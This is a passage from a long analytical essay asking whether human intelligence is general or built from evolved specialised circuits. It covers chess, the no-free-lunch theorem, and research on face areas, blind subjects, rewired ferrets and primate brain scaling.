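A defender of the paper could say that people do learn such things, but badly compared with what is possible. This claim is more plausible, and one reason to believe it is Moravec's paradox, the observation that many tasks that are easy for people are hard for computers, and the reverse. LeCun said on the podcast that computers could do calculus decades ago, while robots still could not do what any cat can. How difficult a task feels is therefore a poor guide to how much computation it needs. Seeing and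 walking feel easy because evolution equipped people for them, which supports premise 1 for perception and movement.

### What chess shows

Both sides used chess as an example, and it supports a different verdict under each meaning of generality.

| Meaning of "general" | What chess suggests about people |
|---|---|
| Doing many tasks now | Most adults play badly or not at all |
| Learning many tasks efficiently | A beginner can learn the rules in an afternoon, and strong players need far fewer games than programs that teach themselves |
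| Computing anything computable | With enough paper and time, a person could work through a chess program by hand |
| Performing well in all computable environments | Chess is one environment among infinitely many, so skill at it adds little to the total |

Goldfeder and colleagues argue that Magnus Carlsen, widely considered the greatest chess player in history, is good at chess only by human standards. Computer programs play much better, and writing one isn't especially hard with modern computers. Carlsen has spent most of his life on the game, so they take his level as roughly the best that human adaptation can achieve.

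Hassabis thought it more remarkable that people had invented chess at all, along with science and the Boeing 747. He also found it incredible that Carlsen could play so well with limited memory, limited time for each move and a brain that evolved for hunting and gathering.

People could in principle match a chess program by following its instructions, but they would be far too slow in practice. If a program examines a million positions in a second and a person needs a minute for each, she would have to work for almost two years without sleep to reproduce one second of the program's play. A standard that ignores this difference cannot settle whether people are good at chess. But people wrote the program and can use it, so their unaided play also understates what they can achieve. Similarly, no single person could design and build a 747, so Hassabis's examples show what people can do together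 over generations with writing and tools. A fair comparison with an AI has to allow tools to both sides or to neither.

LeCun's own explanation of why people are bad at chess creates a problem for premise 2. The number of possible moves and replies grows exponentially as a player looks further ahead, and The Decoder quotes LeCun as saying that people lack the speed and memory to explore them. Many kinds of thinking rely on speed and memory, so if LeCun is right, a person with a much larger memory and a faster brain might play far better without any new circuit for chess. The gap between Carlsen and a computer is therefore weak evidence that people need a chess module.

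A program that plays a game better than a person is not necessarily general. On the Bankless podcast, Yudkowsky said that people cannot improve on the moves of a leading chess program, but added that it plays "on a very narrow board".

### The no-free-lunch theorem

Hassabis and his critics both accept the no-free-lunch theorem but draw different conclusions from it. Wolpert and Macready proved it in 1997 for methods that search a finite set of options for the best one. Let f be a function that assigns a value to each option, and let A and B be any two methods that never try the same option twice. After any number of tries, m,

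total over all f of score(A, f, m) = total over all f of score(B, f, m)

In other words, if A beats B on some problems, B must make up the difference on the others.

The same reasoning applies to learning. Suppose a lamp has three on-off switches, and so eight possible settings. The lamp is either lit or dark at each setting, so it could behave in 2⁸, or 256, ways. A learner has seen seven of the settings and must guess the eighth. Two behaviours still fit what she has seen, one with the lamp lit at the eighth setting and one with it dark. Across all 256 behaviours, any method of guessing is right exactly 128 times, so a method that looks for patterns does no better than one that always guesses the opposite.

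This result assumes that all 256 behaviours count equally. Someone building a real lamp is much more likely to make it light up when at least two switches are on than to wire it according to eight coin tosses. If simple behaviours are more common, a learner who prefers simple rules will usually do better than chance. The theorem is therefore compatible with a single broad bias that helps in many domains.

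Goldfeder and colleagues use the theorem to argue that a definition of AGI covering everything computable sets an impossible goal. They call Legg and Hutter's definition unfeasible because strong performance on so many tasks would require unlimited resources. But Legg and Hutter give simple environments much more weight than complicated ones, so the theorem does not apply to their measure, and one agent can score higher than another. No finite agent can do well in every environment, but the measure can still rank agents even if none is perfect.

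The paper also argues that a system that divided a finite amount of energy among infinitely many tasks would have almost none for each. This argument is not decisive, because effort spent on one task can help with others. A child who learns arithmetic, for example, can use it for shopping, navigation and chemistry. The paper acknowledges that learning several tasks together can improve performance when the tasks share a structure, though it can also make performance worse.

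### Counting the problems people cannot solve

In a 2019 interview, transcribed in AI Podcast Clips' *Yann LeCun*, LeCun offered what he called a "quasi-mathematical demonstration" of how specialised people are. About a million nerve fibres leave each eye. He imagined that each fibre was either active or inactive, and asked how many different yes-or-no judgements were possible about the million signals. He said the visual cortex could compute only a minute fraction of them.

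The lamp is a small version of the same problem. Three inputs have 2³ = 8 patterns and allow 2⁸ = 256 yes-or-no functions. Ten inputs have 1,024 patterns and allow 2^1,024 functions, a number with 309 digits. In general, n inputs allow 2^(2^n) functions. In the transcript, LeCun gives 2^1,000,000 as the number of functions for the eye, but that is the number of input patterns. The correct number of functions is 2^(2^1,000,000), which makes his case stronger.

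If B bits are enough to describe any device of a given kind completely, there are at most 2^B such devices, and together they can compute at most 2^B functions. Suppose a full description of a brain takes 10¹⁵ bits, or ten bits for each of a hundred trillion synapses. Fifty yes-or-no signals, far fewer than the eye's million, can form about 1.1 × 10¹⁵ patterns. A function that answers yes or no to each pattern can be chosen in about 2^(1.1 × 10¹⁵) ways, so there are far more such functions than possible brains of that size.

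The arithmetic is correct, but the limit applies to every possible mind. A computer that stored one bit on each of the roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms in the observable universe would have too few bits to specify an arbitrary function of 266 binary inputs. An AI that rewrote itself could change which functions it computed, but it would face the same kind of limit at any moment. If this makes people "ridiculously specialized", as LeCun put it, then the AI in premise 5 is too, and the count gives no reason to think that one is more general than the other.

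People miss very little by being unable to learn most functions, because most functions have no pattern. A function has a pattern if someone can describe it more briefly than by listing its output for every input. "Yes if at least two switches are on" is a pattern. There are far fewer short descriptions than functions, so fewer than one function in 1,000 has a description even 11 bits shorter than the complete list of its outputs. No learner could predict a new output of a patternless function from the earlier ones. Human intelligence relies on regularities that recur everywhere, as in Yudkowsky's example of steel on the moon. These regularities cover a large share of the problems people meet, even though they cover only a tiny share of all functions.

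LeCun anticipated part of this objection. He said people think they are general because they cannot imagine tasks beyond their comprehension. He gave the example of a gas. Physicists describe it with a few numbers, such as pressure and temperature, and know almost nothing about how each molecule moves. They call the missing information entropy. LeCun suggested that those movements may have a strong structure that people are "just not wired to perceive". This is possible but speculative, and the few numbers that people do know are enough to design an engine.

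LeCun's best example was to imagine cutting a baby's optic nerve and reconnecting the fibres in a random order that stayed fixed for life. All the information would still reach the brain, but he was sure the child would never see as well as other people, because cells in the visual cortex connect mainly to their neighbours, and signals from neighbouring points in the world would now arrive far apart. A neural network in which every unit received every signal would learn equally well with or without the scrambling, though it would normally need more examples than a locally connected network to learn from unscrambled pictures.

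This problem has plenty of structure, but the human visual system could probably not learn to solve it. That makes it much better evidence of specialisation than the number of patternless functions. People can still get round such limits with reasoning and tools. Neighbouring points in a scene usually have similar brightness, so a scientist with a long recording of the scrambled signals could look for fibres whose signals tended to match, work out which ones had once been neighbours, and build a device to put them back in order.

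### Generality as something a mind has or lacks

LeCun's critics tend to treat generality as a matter of degree. *A Case for the Least Forgiving Take On Alignment*, an essay on AI safety, defends the more radical view that a system either has general intelligence or lacks it. The essay compares general intelligence to Turing-completeness, the ability to carry out any computation. A system that falls just short of Turing-completeness cannot do everything a complete one can, however large it becomes. The essay also draws a comparison with probability theory, whose rules follow from a few basic requirements for consistent reasoning.

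Human intelligence is general, according to the essay, because people can model any mathematical object. They do this partly by abstraction, which leaves them much less to remember. A chess player thinks of a long series of moves as a strategy, for example, and people think of a crowd of traders as a market. Some systems are too complicated to hold in one person's head, but pencil and paper help, and the author regards this as a limit on how much people can model, not on what kinds of things they can model. Any agent also needs a way to summarise whatever it meets, because the world is much bigger than its mind.

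If this is right, premise 5 is wrong as stated. A self-modifying AI might be faster than people and remember more, but it could not be more general, because people are already fully general. The view also conflicts with Yudkowsky's view that generality is a matter of degree, though the author says the essay does not represent Yudkowsky's views.

However, Turing-completeness is a poor model for what makes people impressive. The essay concedes that it "doesn't take much" to achieve. Conway's Game of Life, in which squares on a grid switch on and off by a few fixed rules, can in principle carry out any computation, but it is not a practical way to design a bridge. People differ from it in how quickly they find good solutions, which is a matter of degree.

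The view is also difficult to test. The author expects a mind's general component to be weak at first, with little computing power and little influence over the rest of the mind. Modern humans likewise spent thousands of years as hunter-gatherers before they built civilisations. An observer might therefore see gradual improvement even if the underlying change were sudden. The same difficulty arises with the language models of the time. A model told that a made-up word meant −1 could correctly add 3 to it and answer 2. The author thought that the model was filling in a ready-made procedure for variables and that such models could not create new procedures. But a general reasoner would give the same answer, and the author admits that outside tests cannot easily distinguish the two until a system becomes far more capable than people. There is therefore little evidence that general intelligence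 is an all-or-nothing property.

### The case against a single scale

The opposite view is that generality comes in degrees but has too many dimensions for one number to capture. In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) define intelligence as the capacity to use information to achieve goals in environments. A mind is more general if it can achieve a broader range of goals in a broader range of environments. Chilson and Schwitzgebel argue that nobody has a principled way to weight the many possible goals and environments.

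Whether an AI or a person scores higher on general intelligence can depend on how much each skill counts. Suppose an AI scores 9 out of 10 at coding and 1 at cooking, while a person scores 4 and 5. If both skills count equally, the AI has the higher average, 5 to 4.5. If cooking counts twice as much as coding, the person does, by about 4.7 to 3.7. Neither choice of weights is obviously right, and real comparisons involve thousands of skills. Legg and Hutter's formula derives the weights from the length of computer programs, which has no obvious connection to what matters to anybody.

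Oldenburg, Dhar and Søgaard (2025), in *Realist and Pluralist Conceptions of Intelligence and Their Implications on AI Research*, trace this disagreement to two conceptions of intelligence. Realists think that all minds have one universal capacity to different degrees, while pluralists think there are many capacities with no common measure. Desert ants, for instance, find their way home by tracking how far and in which direction they have walked. This works well on featureless ground but would work badly in a forest, where remembering landmarks works better. A realist says that ants and people solve the same problem, finding a path, in different ways, while a pluralist says that only a human observer sees a single problem there. Oldenburg and colleagues point out a problem with pluralism. If every way of coping with an environment counts as intelligence, every surviving species is intelligent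 and the word no longer distinguishes anything.

Using people as the standard does not solve the problem either. Chilson and Schwitzgebel observe that people have raised the standard whenever machines met it, as with chess, and ask why apes should not be the standard instead. People cannot sense electric fields in water or calculate a hundred digits of pi in their heads. The psychologist Steven Pinker similarly complains that people usually define AGI either circularly, as being "smarter than humans in every way", or as a mystical power to solve any problem.

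One striking success or failure cannot settle how general a mind is. An image-recognition program may mistake a strawberry for a toy poodle, which no person would do, but people fall for optical illusions, and those mistakes would look just as foolish to a mind immune to them. Language models have scored above the human average on IQ tests without being able to do most of what people with such scores can do. Chilson and Schwitzgebel call this unfamiliar mixture of strengths and weaknesses "strange intelligence" and expect it to persist in AI. Yudkowsky said on Bankless in 2023 that it was "genuinely ambiguous" whether ChatGPT was more or less general than a chimpanzee.

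Some comparisons survive these objections. A mind that is at least as good as another at every task, and better at some, ranks higher however one weights the tasks. Even if it is worse at a few tasks, the weights may hardly affect the ranking. Chilson and Schwitzgebel say that chess programs are narrower than people by almost any plausible measure. Premise 5 could be true in this way if a self-modifying AI matched people in nearly every domain and surpassed them in many. If it improved only at skills such as coding and mathematics, where a program can check its own answers, whether it was more general than people would depend on which tasks one counted.

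## Whether specialised brain regions are built in or learned

Premise 1 attributes human skill to circuits that evolution specialised for particular domains. Adult brains clearly contain specialised circuits, but it is much harder to show that evolution put them there, because an adult brain has already had decades of use by the time it is scanned. Researchers have tried to avoid this problem by raising monkeys that never see a face, scanning newborn babies, and studying people and animals whose visual cortex has never had normal signals from the eyes.

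### Specialised regions in adults

The best-studied example is a small area on the underside of the brain. Kanwisher, McDermott and Chun (1997), in *The Fusiform Face Area*, found it with functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which tracks the changes in blood oxygen that follow nerve cell activity. In 12 of the 15 people they tested, part of a ridge called the fusiform gyrus was significantly more active when the person looked at faces than at assorted common objects. They marked out this area separately in each person and then ran new tests on it, comparing faces with scrambled faces, houses and hands. The new tests were important because, among thousands of small cubes of brain tissue, a few will respond more strongly to faces by chance, but those cubes would be unlikely to keep doing so in a new test.

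Imaging shows that an area responds to faces, but not that people need it to recognise them, so researchers also study brain damage. An injury can remove face recognition and spare object recognition, or the reverse. In 1997 Morris Moscovitch and colleagues described a man, known as C.K., who had great trouble recognising objects and reading words after a head injury but recognised upright faces normally. If faces were simply harder to recognise than other things, no injury could spare face recognition and impair the rest. However, the effects of an injury can be hard to attribute to one area. Stroke damage follows the blood vessels rather than the borders between functions, and it often cuts fibres that were only passing through the damaged area.

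Electrical stimulation is more precise. Surgeons sometimes place electrodes on the brains of people with severe epilepsy to find where their seizures begin. In 2012 Josef Parvizi and colleagues used such electrodes to pass a weak current through the face area of one man, who reported that the face of the person in front of him had turned into somebody else's. His perception of objects changed much less. The area evidently contributes to seeing faces. However, current can spread to connected areas, and the method can only be used on patients who already need the electrodes.

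Language also has its own network. Researchers usually find it by comparing brain activity while people read or hear sentences with activity while they read or hear strings of made-up words. The areas that respond more to sentences are in the frontal and temporal lobes. In most people the response is stronger on the left, but Makin and Krakauer (2023), in *Against cortical reorganisation*, point out that the matching areas on the right respond too. Evelina Fedorenko and colleagues reported in 2011 that most of the language areas respond little or not at all to arithmetic, music or tests of short-term memory. An adult who has a large stroke on the left side can develop global aphasia, losing most of their ability to speak and understand language.

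All this evidence would look the same if the face area had formed through years of looking at faces. Practised readers have an area that responds to written words, and that specialisation is learned rather than inherited.

### Monkeys that never saw a face

To find out what experience contributes, Arcaro, Schade and colleagues (2017), in *Seeing faces is necessary for face-patch formation*, raised three macaque monkeys without letting them see a face. The people who hand-reared them wore welders' masks. They played with the monkeys several times a day and gave them bright toys and furry surrogates that hung from the cage and moved. A curtain hid the other monkeys in the room, but the three could still hear and smell them.

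Four normally raised monkeys served as controls. Monkeys raised this way have face patches, the counterparts of the human face area, by the age of 200 days, and the controls consistently had four or five of them along a groove in the temporal lobe. In the face-deprived monkeys the patches were weak, inconsistent or missing. Arcaro and colleagues also compared each monkey's map of face responses from one scanning session to the next, leaving out tissue that responded selectively to objects. The maps correlated at 0.72 in the controls and 0.02 in the deprived monkeys, on a scale where 1 means the same pattern and 0 means no relation.

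The rest of their visual system developed much as usual. Areas for bodies, scenes and hands formed in roughly the normal places. The hand areas were larger than in the controls, averaging 311 cubic millimetres against 202. These monkeys had seen plenty of hands, both their own and their keepers'.

Arcaro and colleagues explain the result by where monkeys look. From birth, a macaque's visual cortex is laid out as a map of the retina, with neighbouring points on the retina sending signals to neighbouring points in the cortex. Monkeys look straight at faces, so faces repeatedly fall on the centre of the retina, and the cortex that serves the centre learns to respond to them. Scenes extend to the edges of the visual field, and scene areas form in the cortex that serves the edges. This would explain how every normal monkey develops face patches in the same places without inheriting a template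 of a face.

Scans of infant monkeys count against the alternative that face patches exist at birth and wither without use. In *Development of the macaque face-patch system*, the same laboratory scanned four infant monkeys as they grew up among other monkeys, two of them frequently from the age of ten days. Face patches were not present at birth and emerged gradually over five or six months.

Human babies seem to be quicker. Heather Kosakowski and colleagues reported in 2022 that infants between two and nine months old already have areas that respond selectively to faces, bodies and scenes, in the same places as in adults. But a two-month-old has usually looked at faces every day of her life, so the finding doesn't show whether these areas are built in or form quickly.

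The timing of experience also seems to matter. According to *A Whole-Brain Topographic Ontology*, a review by the same group, the deprived monkeys' face areas never became as strong as normal, even after the animals began seeing faces. This may be because of a critical period, a stretch of early life when the brain is unusually easy to shape.

It is less clear whether monkeys are drawn to faces before they have seen any. Arcaro and colleagues found that their deprived monkeys did not look at faces more than at other things, and concluded that the preference is learned. But *Face processing in animal models* describes Japanese macaques that went several months without seeing a face and afterwards still preferred faces, both human and monkey. When they then saw mainly one kind, their preference narrowed to it. Differences in species, age or method may explain the conflict, and three deprived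 monkeys are too few to resolve it. An early attraction to faces would also be much simpler than a face patch. It could be a crude tendency to look at two dark spots above a third, which would still give a young monkey plenty of practice with faces.

### Faces known by touch

Experiments with people born blind seem at first to contradict the monkey results. In *Visual experience is not necessary for the development of face-selectivity*, Ratan Murty, Teng and colleagues (2020) asked participants in a scanner to feel 3D-printed faces, hands, chairs and mazes. A rotating ring brought them the objects in turn, according to MIT News' *Face-specific brain area responds to faces even in people born blind*. Fifteen of the participants reported being blind since birth. When they touched faces, their fusiform face area responded more than when they touched the other objects, and about as strongly as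 in sighted people who handled the same models.

Ratan Murty and colleagues used the same participants to test several explanations of why the face area always forms in the same spot. These people had received no signals from the centre of the retina, so the explanation that Arcaro and colleagues gave for monkeys cannot fully account for the area's location in humans. Another proposed explanation was a preference for curved shapes, but the area responded no more to spheres and eggs than to cubes.

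The area's connections better predicted where face responses would appear. Ratan Murty and colleagues measured how closely activity in the area rose and fell with activity in other parts of the brain. A computer model trained on these patterns and face responses in sighted people could predict where the responses would appear in blind people, and a model trained on blind people could do the same for sighted people. Nancy Kanwisher, the senior researcher, thinks that connections present at birth may help determine what the area becomes. But the measurements came from adults, whose connections had also had decades to adapt to what the area was doing.

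Sound produces similar results. *Development of visual category selectivity in ventral visual cortex* (2017) reports that when 14 people born blind heard natural sounds related to faces, bodies, scenes and objects, their visual cortex distinguished these categories.

*Visual experience is necessary for dissociation of responses to faces versus language*, a follow-up conference abstract, confirms that faces felt by hand activate an area at or near the usual place in blind people, at least on the left. But the same tissue also responded to Braille and spoken words. In 15 sighted people, the tissue that preferred faces did not respond to words in this way. If this holds up in a full publication, blind people have a response to faces but no module specialised for them. Something other than vision puts the response in its usual place, but visual experience makes the area specialise in faces at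 the expense of language.

The results from the monkeys and the blind participants conflict less than they seem to. The participants had never seen a face, but they had lived among people all their lives, could touch their own faces and had learned to tell many voices apart. The monkeys had grown up with almost no exposure to faces in any form. Both results would make sense if inherited connections favour one region for recognising individuals, and experience then develops that ability through whichever sense is available. This is a guess, since no one has run an experiment that separates the effects of inherited connections and experience in the same species.

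### Faces or fine distinctions

According to the expertise hypothesis, the fusiform face area handles any category whose members a person has learned to tell apart individually, and it responds more to faces only because nearly everyone is an expert on them. Most people can distinguish hundreds of faces despite their shared layout of eyes, nose and mouth, much as a birdwatcher can distinguish similar warblers. Yudkowsky mentioned a suggestion of this kind in 2002.

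Supporters have tested the idea on experts. *Interaction between perceptual and cognitive processing well acknowledged in perceptual expertise research* lists studies that link the face area to expertise in cars, birds, chess and Digimon cartoon characters. Some researchers trained people on Greebles, objects invented for such experiments, and reported that the area responded more to Greebles afterwards.

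Other evidence comes from turning pictures upside down, which makes faces much harder to recognise but has less effect on most other things. Rhea Diamond and Susan Carey reported in the 1980s that dog experts had the same difficulty with upside-down dogs. They argued that the effect appears when all members of a category share one arrangement of parts and the viewer has learned to tell them apart by small differences in spacing. However, Rachel Robbins and Elinor McKone later failed to replicate the result, as *Beyond perceptual expertise* notes.

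*Is increased activation in the fusiform face area to Greebles* raises a different problem with the Greeble experiments, which is that Greebles may activate the area because they look like faces. Experts also tend to be enthusiasts. A car lover pays closer attention to cars than other people do, and attention increases activity in many visual areas.

The dispute remains open, but neither outcome would give premise 1 much support. If the expertise hypothesis is right, the brain's best-known specialised circuit serves any fine visual distinction that a person practises. If it is wrong, the area is specific to faces in adults, but the evidence from monkeys still suggests that it became specific through experience.

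### Cortex that receives the wrong signals

Some neuroscientists have tried to change what a piece of cortex does by changing its input. In the best-known series of experiments, Mriganka Sur and his colleagues operated on day-old ferrets, diverting nerve fibres from the eyes into the part of the thalamus (a relay station deep in the brain) that normally passes sound signals to the auditory cortex. Makin and Krakauer recount that the ferrets' auditory cortex came to resemble visual cortex. It developed patches of cells that each responded to lines at a particular angle. Its internal connections, which the surgeons had not touched, also took on a pattern like that of the visual cortex.

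Laurie von Melchner, Sarah Pallas and Sur tested in 2000 whether such ferrets could see with this cortex. They rewired one side of the brain and trained the animals to respond differently to lights and sounds. The ferrets correctly treated lights presented to the rewired side as lights. Destroying the normal visual relay on that side made little difference to their performance, so they were not relying on what remained of the normal route. When the researchers then destroyed the rewired auditory cortex, the ferrets largely stopped detecting lights presented to that side, though they could still detect sounds.

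Simpler interventions support the same conclusion. *Short-Term Visual Deprivation, Tactile Acuity, and Haptic Solid Shape Discrimination* describes an experiment in which Dianna Kahn and Leah Krubitzer removed both eyes from opossum pups four days after birth. In the adult animals, cells in what would have been the primary visual cortex responded to touch, sound or both.

In people born blind, the visual cortex seems to take on functions that aren't tied to any particular sense. Marina Bedny and colleagues reported in 2011 that parts of it respond to spoken sentences much as ordinary language areas do. *Functional reorganization of the visual cortex in blindness* (Xiao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reviews the many studies that followed. The responses to language are stronger for meaningful words than for nonsense, and stronger for complicated grammar than for simple grammar. People with stronger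 responses also do better on grammatical tasks. Other parts of the visual cortex respond to mental arithmetic, and respond more strongly when the sums are harder. The language and arithmetic responses are stronger or more finely divided in people born blind than in those who lost their sight as adults, which suggests that some of this reorganisation is possible only early in life.

Bedny draws the radical conclusion from such findings that the cortex is "cognitively pluripotent" at birth, by analogy with stem cells that can turn into many types of tissue. On this view, the function an area develops depends on the signals it receives, which depend on its connections and the person's experiences.

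*Visual experience shapes functional connectivity between occipital and non-visual networks* (Tian, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) compared 475 infants about two weeks old with 30 blind adults and 50 sighted ones. It measured how closely activity in the visual cortex rose and fell with activity elsewhere in the brain while participants had no task to do. In sighted adults, the visual areas beyond the primary one are more closely coupled to areas for hearing, touch and movement than to the prefrontal cortex, which supports planning and other demanding thought. In blind adults, they are more closely coupled to the prefrontal cortex. The infants' overall pattern was more like that of the blind adults (a correlation of 0.72) than that of the sighted adults (0.52), which suggests that visual experience helps produce the sighted pattern.

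Vision therefore seems to help create what neuroscientists had taken for the brain's normal arrangement. But unlike in blind adults, the babies' visual cortex did not yet have especially strong links to the prefrontal cortex on the same side of the head, and its language and arithmetic areas did not yet pair up with their prefrontal counterparts. The babies' primary visual cortex fell between those of blind and sighted adults. The babies were also asleep in the scanner, which weakens the comparison because sleep affects how brain areas work together.

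Further evidence comes from sensory substitution, in which a device converts signals from one sense into another. Pope considers it a sign that brain architecture does not constrain people very much. Arbel, Heimler and Amedi trained adults who were born blind to recognise faces from soundscapes, patterns of sound that a program produces from an image (*Face shape processing via visual-to-auditory sensory substitution*, 2022). Plaza, Renier and colleagues similarly taught blind people to distinguish simple drawings of faces from houses and other shapes (*Sound-encoded faces activate the left fusiform face area in the early blind*, 2023).

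Pope is right that this learning is impressive, because our ancestors never perceived faces through sound. Yet in both experiments, sounds representing faces activated the fusiform area that sighted people use for faces. The experiments therefore show both that people learn flexibly and that something strongly favours one location for processing faces.

### The case against reorganisation

Makin and Krakauer believe that neuroscientists have badly misread this kind of evidence. They count an area as reorganised only if it receives a new input, performs a computation it does not perform in an ordinary brain, and thereby contributes to behaviour. They find no case that meets all three conditions, and argue that apparently new functions are usually old ones that have become stronger or begun to work on different signals.

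Makin and Krakauer accept that the ferrets are a striking case. But surgeons created the new input, and the behavioural test required only that the ferrets detect a light, so nobody showed that the animals used the new map of line angles for anything. Auditory and visual cortex also have similar internal circuits, and the original experimenters suggested that the primary sensory areas all do much the same thing to whatever signals arrive. Makin and Krakauer ask whether the operation would have worked if the signals had gone to the prefrontal cortex, which is built differently, but no one knows.

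Deaf cats are perhaps their best example. Experimenters can temporarily switch off a patch of a cat's cortex by cooling it. In hearing cats, cooling one patch of auditory cortex affected only their ability to turn towards sounds. In cats deafened soon after birth, cooling the same patch almost abolished their ability to turn towards a light on the side opposite the cooled patch. The patch still helped the cats locate things, but by sight instead of sound. Cooling the primary auditory cortex had no effect on the deaf cats' vision, and cooling an ordinary visual area disrupted vision in both groups.

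Similarly, some babies who have a stroke on the left side of the brain around the time of birth grow up with normal language, which scans show is mainly on the right. But the right-hand areas already respond to sentences in most people, so they did not need to acquire an entirely new ability. Many children who have had these strokes also have lasting difficulties with movement or thought, which would not be expected if the brain were fully flexible.

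Makin and Krakauer interpret the research on blindness similarly. Sighted people who learn Braille by touch also activate the visual area for written words. The visual cortex of blind people groups the sounds of different kinds of object in roughly the same way that the visual cortex of sighted people groups pictures. Magnetic pulses over the visual cortex have doubled blind people's errors in reading Braille, which suggests that the area contributes something. But the pulses disrupted reading more there than over the area for touch in the reading hand. Makin and Krakauer see this as a reason for caution, because the effects of a pulse can spread to connected areas.

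Their argument is convincing for the senses, where many areas keep their old function but take their information from a different source. It is less convincing for language, because grammar has little in common with anything the visual cortex does in sighted people. Xiao and colleagues reply that amplifying weak existing inputs does not seem enough to explain responses that vary with the task and its difficulty. They concede that no one has conclusively shown an entirely new computation in the visual cortex of blind people. Georgetown University's *A Brain Fingerprint* (2024) describes a study that adds to the doubts about a fixed plan, because the connections of the primary visual cortex in people born blind formed a pattern unique to each person.

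The most important part of the critique for premise 1 is the alternative it proposes, that several areas of cortex can perform the same operation on sights, sounds and touch. If so, these areas are less specialised than their names suggest. Makin and Krakauer insist that an inherited "blueprint" limits what each area can become, so no area can learn to do just anything. But broadly useful operations in fixed places would still serve many domains that did not exist when the blueprint evolved.

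### A general learner with biases

Pope thinks evolution gave the brain a biased but general learning process, which he compares to the transformer, the network architecture behind most current language models. Engineers developed the transformer for language and tested candidate designs only on language, yet with almost no changes it also learns to recognise images, process audio and act in games. Pope thinks that evolution similarly selected brains only for how well they handled ancestral problems, but produced a learning process that is useful far beyond them.

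The comparison shows that this can happen, but not that it did happen in the brain. The engineers made a few deliberate choices and preferred a simple design, while evolution had hundreds of millions of years to add special parts wherever they helped.

Jacob Cannell, an AI researcher and engineer, defended a more sweeping version in a 2015 essay, *The Brain as a Universal Learning Machine*. He argued that the cortex begins as general-purpose circuitry with little content, and that the modules scientists find in adults form through learning. He thought a modest set of older circuits provides rewards and some guidance early in life. Some neuroscientists also support this idea. *Selected Principles of Pankseppian Affective Neuroscience* presents the view of Jaak Panksepp, who studied emotion in animals and called the neocortex "fundamentally tabula rasa at birth", or a blank slate.

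Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who trained as a physicist, argues that about 96% of the human brain by volume, including the whole cortex, "learns from scratch". By this he means that its signals are at first no more useful to the baby than random ones, and become useful only through learning. The genome still determines the layout, the main connections and the rules of learning. The remaining few per cent, chiefly the brainstem and hypothalamus, contains circuits that evolution wired for particular functions, such as hunger, pain and simple reactions to sights and sounds. These circuits steer the rest of the brain by determining what feels rewarding and what deserves attention.

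Byrnes's version fits the evidence about faces well. A map of the retina and long-distance connections are both parts of a layout. A crude attraction to faces could come from the brainstem, and the cortex would then learn to recognise individuals from what the baby looked at. Cannell's picture of a nearly uniform cortex fits less well, since areas of cortex differ from an early age in their chemistry, cell arrangement and connections.

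Children who gain their sight late are harder for all these writers to explain. Some were born with dense cataracts and had them removed as late as age 12. Makin and Krakauer report that such children perceive some things immediately and are susceptible to the Ponzo illusion, in which converging lines, like railway tracks, make two equal bars look unequal. If the cortex had to learn vision from scratch, these children should not see this way on the first day.

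Some light may have got through the cataracts, and the cortex could have learned from it. Makin and Krakauer answer this objection with an experiment in which fish developed working visual circuits without any of the activity that normally accompanies development. This is a weak answer because fish have no cortex and see mainly with a part of the midbrain that Byrnes expects evolution to have wired. Still, the evidence from the children is a reason to suspect that evolution built more into human vision than a general learning rule.

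"Learning from scratch" is also hard to falsify, because it allows the genome so much influence over layout and attention that almost any regular outcome can be attributed to a bias. Strong evidence against it would be a patch of cortex that did a complicated, specific job the first time it received the relevant signals, with no earlier activity from which it could have learned.

### Whether human brains are just larger

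Pope also claims that human brains differ from those of other primates mainly in scale, and probably not in the relative sizes of their regions or in how they mature. If he is right, evolution added few new circuits to the human line, and people can do calculus or write programs mostly because they have more of what monkeys and apes already had.

Counts of brain cells support him. In 2009 Frederico Azevedo, Suzana Herculano-Houzel and their colleagues dissolved human brains into a uniform liquid, counted the cell nuclei in samples and estimated an average of about 86 billion nerve cells per brain. The human brain is about three times as large as a chimpanzee's, but its number of nerve cells is close to what one would expect of a primate with a brain that size.

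The proportions differ somewhat, however. Chad Donahue and colleagues estimated in 2018 that the prefrontal cortex's share of the whole cortex is up to 1.9 times as large in humans as in macaques and 1.2 times as large as in chimpanzees. Other researchers define the prefrontal cortex differently and find little or no disproportion. The wiring has also changed. In 2008 James Rilling and colleagues traced a bundle of fibres that links frontal and temporal areas important for language, and found that its branch into the temporal lobe was much larger in humans than in chimpanzees and macaques.

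Pope's claim is weakest on the timing of development. In 2012 Xiling Liu and colleagues found that the activity of genes involved in building synapses in the prefrontal cortex peaked before the age of one in chimpanzees and macaques but at around five in humans. A brain that stays adaptable for longer has more time to learn from other people, and it may learn different things than a brain that simply has more cells would.

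Pope is therefore right about cell numbers but too quick to dismiss the other differences. Those differences still do not establish premise 1. More prefrontal cortex and a longer childhood should help with many tasks. Only the bundle of fibres between language areas looks like an adaptation to a single domain, and because it is a connection, it does not by itself contain any knowledge of language.

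### Fixed wiring, early bias and learning

Premise 1 runs together several ways in which a brain could come to have a specialised circuit.

| Origin | What evolution supplies | Examples | What experience does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed wiring | A circuit that works without relevant practice | Control of the heartbeat, and probably the reflex that pulls a hand from a hot stove | Adjusts it at most |
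| Early bias | A layout, a set of connections or an attraction that makes one result likely | The map of the retina in newborn monkeys, and the usual location of face responses | Produces the specialised circuit, perhaps only if it comes early enough |
| Learned specialisation | A general capacity to learn, with no preparation for the particular task | Telling Greebles apart | Creates the skill from whatever older circuits fit |

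Faces are the best case for premise 1, but even the evidence on faces fits an early bias better than fixed wiring. Monkeys that never see a face do not develop normal face patches. People blind from birth still respond to faces in the usual brain region, but that region seems to respond to words as well. A computer model gives another reason not to assume that a face circuit found in adults is specified in the genome. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *The Face Module Emerged in a Deep Convolutional Neural Network*, trained an image-recognition network on pictures without faces, and it still developed units that responded selectively to faces, although they were less selective than usual.

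Language may involve stronger built-in biases. Its areas are in similar places in nearly everyone, and the fibres between them have grown during human evolution. But the network can move to the other side of the brain after an early injury, and in people born blind it appears to extend into the visual cortex. Neither would be likely if language depended on one patch of tissue with detailed built-in wiring.

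The strict version of premise 1, in which skills depend on ready-made circuits, is therefore wrong for most of what the cortex does. A weaker version still holds, in which evolution makes some skills easy to learn by directing attention to the right things, bringing the right signals together and keeping the brain adaptable at the right age. People learn other skills without that help.

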